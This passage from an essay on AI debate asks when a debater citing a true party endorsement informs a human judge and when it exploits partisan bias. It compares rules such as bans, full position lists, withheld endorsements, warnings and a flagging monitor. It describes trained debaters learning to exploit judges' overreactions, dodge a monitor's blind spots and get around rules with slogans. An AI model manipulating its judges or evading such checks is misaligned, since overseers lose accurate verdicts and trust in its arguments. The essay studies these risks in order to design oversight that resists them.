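People carry political trust into questions where it has no place. Woodard describes a study by Joseph Marks and colleagues in which participants classified invented shapes called "blaps". They preferred advice from people who shared their politics to advice from people who were better at the task, even though they could easily see each adviser's record. Sunstein mentions a similar problem in marketing, where a seller makes a real feature of a product seem far more important than it is. A judge who trusts her party on everything would keep the same confidence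 after disclosure, so the disclosure standard would not detect her misplaced trust.

### Does the debater's intention settle the matter?

Some people would say that whether a debater exploits the judge depends on its intent, not on these calculations. Sunstein gives this view some support. He reserves "manipulation" for intentional influence, although he notes that cold weather can change what people do without making them deliberate. Intent also seems to explain why the debater who hides the May amendments does something worse than one who never heard of them.

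However, both debaters leave the judge with the same false impression, so she is as badly informed after the honest mistake as after the trick. A debater with selfish aims can also inform her well. It may mention Party A to the judge with two minutes only because doing so wins debates, but she still gets the best short piece of evidence available.

Intention is an especially poor guide in AI debate because every debater is trying to win. Sunstein argues that manipulation is more ethically objectionable when the manipulator's goals are self-interested and when the influence bypasses deliberation. A system rewarded for winning meets the first condition whether it cites a party, a price study or a court ruling. If self-interest alone made an argument exploitative, every argument in a debate would be exploitative, so the distinction has to depend on how the argument affects the judge's reasoning.

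It is also unclear what intention would mean for a system that learned to mention parties because training rewarded doing so. It is more useful to ask where the reward came from. Suppose mentioning Party A raises the debater's chance of winning by 4 percentage points with judges who weigh endorsements properly and by 20 with judges who overreact. Then most of the reward comes from overreaction, and training has taught the debater to exploit judges, whether or not it has anything we would call a motive.

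Sunstein gives some roles more leeway. Everyone knows that advertisers want to sell things, and he accepts that lawyers may manipulate juries as part of their job. A debate judge likewise knows that both debaters want to win, which gives her some reason to be on guard. But the system's eventual users are not judging a debate, and they may take its answer as neutral advice.

### Does a judge who overreacts have only herself to blame?

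Another objection is that the debater has done nothing wrong by citing a true endorsement. The judge is an adult who knows that both sides are trying to persuade her, and she can also consider the opposing debater's points. On this view, if she gives Party A's name too much weight, that is her mistake.

In *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility*, Millar (2021) argues that individuals do not bear significant responsibility for the harm misinformation causes, and that the only effective remedies involve changing the information environment. His conclusion doesn't apply directly to true endorsements, since they give the judge no false information.

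A stronger reply is that a person can be careless while someone else exploits her carelessness. Sunstein describes how banks responded to a new Federal Reserve Board rule by urging customers to sign up for costly overdraft programmes. Their message, "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection", made people afraid of losing something. Customers could have worked out the cost themselves, but the banks chose wording that worked best on those who did not. Sunstein thinks it reasonable to say that the banks manipulated them.

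The judge is also to blame only if she could have noticed her mistake. Cohen's students could not, since they thought their party had little influence on their opinions even though its label had changed them a great deal. Someone who believes she judged the bill on its merits has no reason to correct for the endorsement. The objection is stronger if she knew about the problem. If the opponent showed her the full count of endorsements and explained that Party A's leaders often back bills she later regrets, and she ignored this, the fault would be largely hers.

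For a developer, though, it matters very little who is at fault. A mistake that many judges make in the same direction will shape the system just as much whether they were careless or blameless.

### Conditions that favour each verdict

Proportion comes closest to what we ordinarily mean by informing someone, but developers will seldom have the figures it requires. The cases suggest conditions that are easier to check. An endorsement is likely to inform a judge who knows little else about the bill, understands what the party usually supports, and wants to know whether the bill suits her values. The endorsement should also cover the bill's current text, and the debater should have had few other endorsers to choose from. When all these conditions hold, the evidence is strong enough that the judge is better off hearing it, even if she overreacts considerably.

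Citing a true endorsement is likely to exploit the judge when the endorsement is weak evidence and she feels strongly about the party. If the question is about prices, or she has already read the bill, the endorsement may justify shifting her estimate by only a few points, but a loyal judge can overshoot by far more than that. A debater that leaves out a date or an amendment makes the problem worse by hiding how weak the evidence is.

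The difficult case is strong evidence and a loyal judge, where the citation passes the accuracy test but fails the proportion test. Much of this disagreement comes from scoring the judge immediately after she hears the endorsement. If the opponent then makes the same three points as before, a judge who had jumped to 91% falls only to 68% and rules for the bill, while a judge who had moved to 73% rules against it.

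## Which debate rules would keep the information and reduce the bias?

Developers can do little about a judge's loyalty to her party, but they write the rules of the debate. A good rule would let a judge with two minutes learn that Party A backs the hospital bill, while preventing a loyal judge from ruling for the bill for that reason alone. The table lists five possible rules. No published experiment appears to have tested any of them in an AI debate, so the evidence comes from surveys, courts and forensic laboratories.

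| Rule | Effect on selection error | Effect on weighting error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban endorsements | Removes it | Removes it, unless the judge guesses the party | The judge loses real evidence |
| List every body's position | Mostly removes it | Little | Disputes over who belongs on the list |
| Withhold endorsements until a first verdict | None | Probably reduces it, and measures it | A longer debate |
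| Show the party's record on similar bills | None | Reduces it, if the judge uses the record | Reading time |
| Warn the judge | Little | Reduces it in some cases | The judge may discount good evidence |

### Banning endorsements, always or case by case

Under a ban on endorsements, debaters can argue about what a bill does but can't mention who backs it. This mainly hurts judges who know little. If Party A has its usual record, a judge who can't assess bills at all is right 75% of the time when she follows the party and 50% when she guesses. A good debate would narrow that gap by teaching her about the bill.

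A ban would also not fully hide the party's position. The judge may already know where Party A stands on a prominent bill, and a debater rewarded for winning could learn to use the party's slogans without naming it.

*Rule 403* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2013) takes a more flexible approach, letting American courts exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value as proof. The committee that drafted the rule defined unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", often an emotional one.

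A debate referee could apply the same test to each endorsement. She would probably admit Party A's support when the question is whether the bill suits the judge's values, and exclude it when the question is whether prices will fall. Rule 403 also covers evidence that needlessly repeats other evidence, such as the support of a patients' group that always follows Party A. Under the committee's notes, courts should consider whether a jury instruction would be enough and whether the point can be proved another way. A referee could similarly try warning the judge first, or ask the debater to quote the bill.

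Unlike the judge in a jury trial, who screens evidence for other people, a debate judge decides the case herself. In *Gulf States Utilities Company v. Ecodyne Corporation* (1981), a trial judge sitting without a jury had to decide why a cooling tower had failed. He refused to consider similar failures at other towers because he would have kept that evidence from a jury. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called this "a useless procedure", reasoning that a judge who can spot an improper inference can also disregard it. According to *Binding Hercules* (2023), courts sitting without juries sometimes admit evidence "for what it is worth" even when a strict reading of the rules would exclude it.

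Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that inadmissible evidence will still influence a judge who has examined it, so one judge should rule on whether to admit it and another should decide the case. Cohen's study gives some reason to expect the same of endorsements, because the students in it did not notice how much party labels had swayed them.

A debate would therefore need a separate referee. A human referee may support a party too, and may see unfair prejudice mainly in endorsements that help the other side. Training also involves thousands of debates, so in practice the referee would have to be an AI model, and the debaters could learn to exploit its mistakes.

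### Listing every position

Under a listing rule, a debater who cites the mayors' association must also show the judge where Party A's other bodies stand. This corrects the selection error in the five-body example, where the judge should have only 23% confidence in a bill that the mayors alone endorsed. The organisers would have to set the list of bodies before the debate and bar debaters from citing anyone else. Otherwise a debater could search for a former minister who agrees with them.

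The list must distinguish opposition from silence. If the mayors endorsed the bill and the other four bodies considered it and refused, the judge should be 23% confident. If the other four never looked at the bill, for reasons unrelated to its quality, their silence is not evidence about it. The mayors' endorsement then has its ordinary likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the judge should be 60% confident.

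A full list can also encourage double counting. If all five bodies endorse the bill but four copy the leadership, the judge should be 60% confident, not 88%. The list should therefore show which bodies make their own decisions, although parties may not want to reveal this.

The organisers could display the list beside the debate so that it doesn't use up the debaters' words. The rule's main limit is that it does nothing about party loyalty. In the earlier example, a loyal judge who learned all five positions still ended at 66%. The case for listing comes from mathematical models of disclosure, and nobody appears to have tested how judges use a full list of party positions.

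### Showing the party's record

A judge who overrates her party's endorsements might change her mind if she saw how the party had handled similar bills. She could read short descriptions of 20 earlier hospital bills, without party names, and mark the ones she would have supported. She would then learn which of them her party had backed. If it backed 8 of the 10 she liked and 3 of the 10 she disliked, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 2.67 for her. The party names must stay hidden until she has marked the bills, or she may just mark the ones her party supported.

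Twenty bills are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% interval around that ratio runs from about 1 to about 7, so an endorsement could justify anything from 50% to 88% confidence. With 200 bills, the interval would narrow to between about 2 and 3.7, but no judge would read that many, and few parties have taken positions on so many similar bills. Debaters would also argue over which bills count as similar, so the organisers should choose them by a fixed rule, such as taking every hospital bill from the past ten years.

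Broockman and colleagues argue that voters are especially likely to misread endorsers they disagree with, which suggests that a record would be most useful to a judge for those endorsers. But a record describes only what a party usually does. Relying on that misled the attentive citizens in Dancey and Sheagley's study, and it could mislead a judge too unless the opponent points out how the current bill differs from earlier ones.

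People may also ignore a record they can see, as participants did in the experiment with invented shapes.

### Withholding endorsements until a first verdict

Forensic laboratories have a similar problem with biasing information. A suspect's confession should not affect whether an examiner judges two fingerprints to match. But *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that counted 29 studies showing confirmation bias, across 14 forensic disciplines.

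Some forensic laboratories now hide information that examiners don't need for their task. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, critics of this practice argue that context makes decisions more accurate. The article also describes a mathematical model by Bill Thompson, in which irrelevant context can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person by lowering an examiner's threshold for declaring a match.

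Unlike a confession, an endorsement can be relevant to the judge's question. It is more like the suspect's fingerprint, which an examiner must see but which may lead her to find matching details in a smudged print from the crime scene. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposes a procedure for this kind of information, called linear sequential unmasking.

1. The examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and records what she sees.
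2. She records how confident she is in each judgment.
3. She sees the suspect's print.
4. She may revise her analysis, but only within limits. For example, a laboratory might cap the number of changes, or require a second examiner to review any change to a confident judgment.

An older version let examiners change anything as long as they documented it. Dror and colleagues object that documenting a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it.

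In a debate, the judge would hear the arguments about the bill, record a verdict and a confidence level, and only then learn who backs it. Limiting later changes makes less sense here, because a judge who is 50% confident should be free to change her mind. But if learning that Party A backs the bill leads her to reverse a verdict she held with 90% confidence, a second judge could review the case.

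Changing the order takes an ideal judge more time but doesn't change her conclusion, since Bayes' rule gives the same answer whichever evidence comes first. It also lets us measure how much weight a judge gave the endorsement, because dividing her odds after seeing it by her odds before gives the likelihood ratio she acted on. The earlier judge who had studied the full text, for example, would have used a ratio of 2.67 instead of 1.1.

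Survey experiments suggest how much giving an early verdict protects people from party cues. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) asked 13,163 American adults in three samples about importing prescription drugs from Canada. Some learned that Democrats tended to favour the policy and Republicans to oppose it, which widened the gap between the two parties' supporters. The table shows how much the gap widened, on a 100-point scale, for people who had given an opinion earlier in the survey and for people who had not.

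| Sample | No earlier answer | Earlier answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmeriSpeak (randomly recruited) | 12.5 points | 5.5 points | 56% |
| Prolific (volunteers) | 9.6 points | 7.2 points | 25% |
| Lucid (volunteers) | 11.0 points | 7.7 points | 30% |

Only the AmeriSpeak reduction was statistically significant, and why the effect shrank is unclear. People may have thought about the policy before answering, or they may not have wanted to contradict themselves. In the same survey, an earlier answer also weakened the effect of a plain fact, the small share of the federal budget that goes on foreign aid, which suggests a general reluctance to change one's answer. A judge with that reluctance would resist good endorsements as well as bad ones.

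Other studies disagree about whether answering first matters. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* that it made little or no difference. Two survey experiments in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* instead supported the idea that asking people twice produces larger effects because it gives them a chance to revise their opinions. Withholding endorsements is therefore better tested as a way to measure a judge's reaction to them than as a way to reduce it.

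### Warning the judge

*Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?* (2026), by the political scientist Diogo Ferrari, is the most direct test of a warning. The *Journal of Politics* published it as a registered report, meaning reviewers assessed the study's design before the results existed.

Ferrari surveyed 798 American adults and analysed the answers of those who supported a party. Participants gave their opinions on four prominent policies, such as the minimum wage and health care, and four obscure ones, such as electronic filing for government agencies. For each policy, Ferrari randomly told them that Republicans in Congress supported it and Democrats opposed it, or the reverse, or nothing about either party.

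Some participants first read a warning that their own party's members of Congress sometimes support policies that many of the party's voters would not support if they thought carefully. The warning then made the same point about the other party. The table shows how many percentage points each party cue moved support for a policy, compared with no cue.

| Participants | Cue | Without the warning | With the warning |
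|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Republicans support, Democrats oppose | +30.4 | +16.6 |
| Republicans | Democrats support, Republicans oppose | −26.0 | −30.0 |
| Democrats | Republicans support, Democrats oppose | −20.2 | −14.2 |
| Democrats | Democrats support, Republicans oppose | +5.2 | +5.7 |

The warning cut the effect of the "Republicans support" cue by 13.8 points among Republicans, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 24.9). Among Democrats the cut was 6 points and only marginally significant (p = 0.085). When the parties' positions were reversed, the warning had no significant effect on either group. It also had no detectable effect on people who saw no party cue, so it did not simply make people more critical of every policy.

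Ferrari began with two competing explanations of how party cues work. If people use the cues as a shortcut to a policy's content, warning them that the shortcut is unreliable should weaken the cues' effect, but if they follow their party out of loyalty, the warning should change little. The Republicans' response to their own party's support fits the first explanation, and the results for the reversed cue fit the second. In a plain summary of the study, *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?*, he suggests that people use the shortcut in some cases and follow their party identity in others.

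Ferrari could rule out that the warning had failed to register, because people who read it became less confident that they could infer a policy's content from its endorsers, and this did not vary by party. Some people therefore kept following a cue after learning to doubt it. The warning may also have had little room to change how Democrats responded to their own party's support, because 85% of them backed the policies without any cue. Ferrari notes that this can't explain why Republicans responded to the warning in only one direction.

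The wording of the warning might explain why Republicans' response to their own party's opposition did not shrink. The warning mentioned parties supporting bad policies but not parties opposing good ones. It gave Republicans no reason to doubt their party's opposition to a policy, so someone drawing careful inferences could have responded just as they did. This explanation fits the Democrats less well, since their response to their own party's opposition shrank slightly, though that could be chance. Repeating the experiment with a warning about mistaken opposition would test the explanation.

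Reducing a judge's response to an endorsement can make her judgment worse. Ferrari did not measure what participants would have thought after studying the policies, so he couldn't tell whether the warning brought them closer to that view. If Party A's endorsement justifies moving from 50% to 73%, a judge who moves only to 62% because of a warning has given good evidence too little weight. A specific warning, such as "Party A endorsed an earlier draft", would be safer because it gives her a reason to discount this endorsement and not others.

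Dror is more pessimistic about warnings in general. He argues that awareness of a bias does not stop it and that trying to suppress it can make it worse. The Republican result suggests that a warning can sometimes help, but more than half of the cue's effect remained, so a warning alone would not be enough for a very loyal judge.

### Adding an agent that flags exploitative arguments

One proposal for AI debate replaces the general warning with a third AI system that watches the debaters. This system, trained on data from more than 130 classic psychology tasks, would score each claim for the risk that the claim exploits a human bias. The judge would either not see claims that scored above a set threshold or see them with a warning and a request to reconsider. Nobody has shown that such a system can recognise exploitation in free-flowing argument.

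Endorsements would be especially hard for a system that scores each sentence alone, because the same endorsement can inform one judge and exploit another's bias.

False alarms would be common too. Suppose 10 of every 100 claims exploit the judge, and the system catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. Fewer than half of its 17 flags would be right. A judge who trusted the flags would discard more good claims than bad ones, and one who noticed the errors might ignore the system.

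Someone would also have to check the flagging agent, which may have political leanings. Developers could start by swapping "Party A" and "Party B" in the same transcripts to see whether its flags change. This test, like the one using résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, doesn't require agreement about which verdict is right. Developers could also hide a random share of the flags from judges to see whether the flags improve verdicts, and have supporters of both parties review a sample of them. If a second AI model did all the checking, developers would have to check that model too.

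If debaters train against a fixed flagging agent, they will learn which phrasings it misses, so its checkers would have to retest it as the debaters improve.

### An experiment to compare the rules

An experiment could compare all five rules by using real but little-known bills from the past, on which both parties took positions. The same two AI debaters would argue each bill in front of human judges, half of them supporters of Party A and half of Party B. Researchers would randomly assign each judge to one of seven groups:

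- debates in which the debaters may cite any true endorsement
- debates with no endorsements
- debates in which any endorsement comes with the full list of positions
- debates that withhold endorsements until the judge has recorded a first verdict
- debates in which any endorsement comes with the party's record on similar bills
- debates that begin with a warning
- debates in which the judge sees the full list and the record, but only after a first verdict

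The last group is worth including because the rules correct different errors. Only the two groups with withheld endorsements should record a first verdict. Asking everyone for one would improve precision but would also impose the withholding rule on every group. Jordan and colleagues report an estimate that, without a first answer, researchers need about 1,000 people to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. At 500 judges per group, seven groups would need 3,500 judges, and studying each party's supporters separately would need 7,000.

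Some weeks later, each judge would study the bills at length, with the full text, expert briefings and no party names. This later verdict would be the standard for assessing her earlier one. She might remember the debate, so she should also study some bills she never saw debated, to show whether the debate had influenced her later views. The standard would still not reflect anything a party knew that the briefings left out.

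The researchers would measure:

- **Accuracy:** how often the debate verdict matches the judge's later, informed one, and how far her confidence was from it.
- **Weight:** how much endorsements moved judges, compared with how much they should have. If judges average 50% without endorsements and 80% with them, they have acted on a ratio of 4. The informed verdicts show how often each party backed bills its supporters came to favour, and so what ratio was justified.
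- **Partisan gap:** how far apart the two parties' supporters are after the debate, compared with the gap between their informed verdicts. A rule that made the gap smaller than that would be hiding real disagreement.
- **Reaction to disclosure:** whether judges change their verdicts after learning why the debater cited an endorsement.
- **Factual accuracy:** whether judges correctly say what a bill did to prices, a question on which endorsements should barely move them.
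- **Cost:** the time each rule takes.

These measures cover three of the four standards for deciding whether a citation informed the judge. The fourth, the reasoning standard, would need interviews, and people's accounts of what influenced them are unreliable.

The researchers should then train the debaters to win under each rule and repeat the experiment. If a rule improves verdicts when the debaters are only following instructions but not after they are trained, the transcripts may show how the debaters got around it, perhaps by using slogans in place of party names or by disputing which earlier bills are similar.
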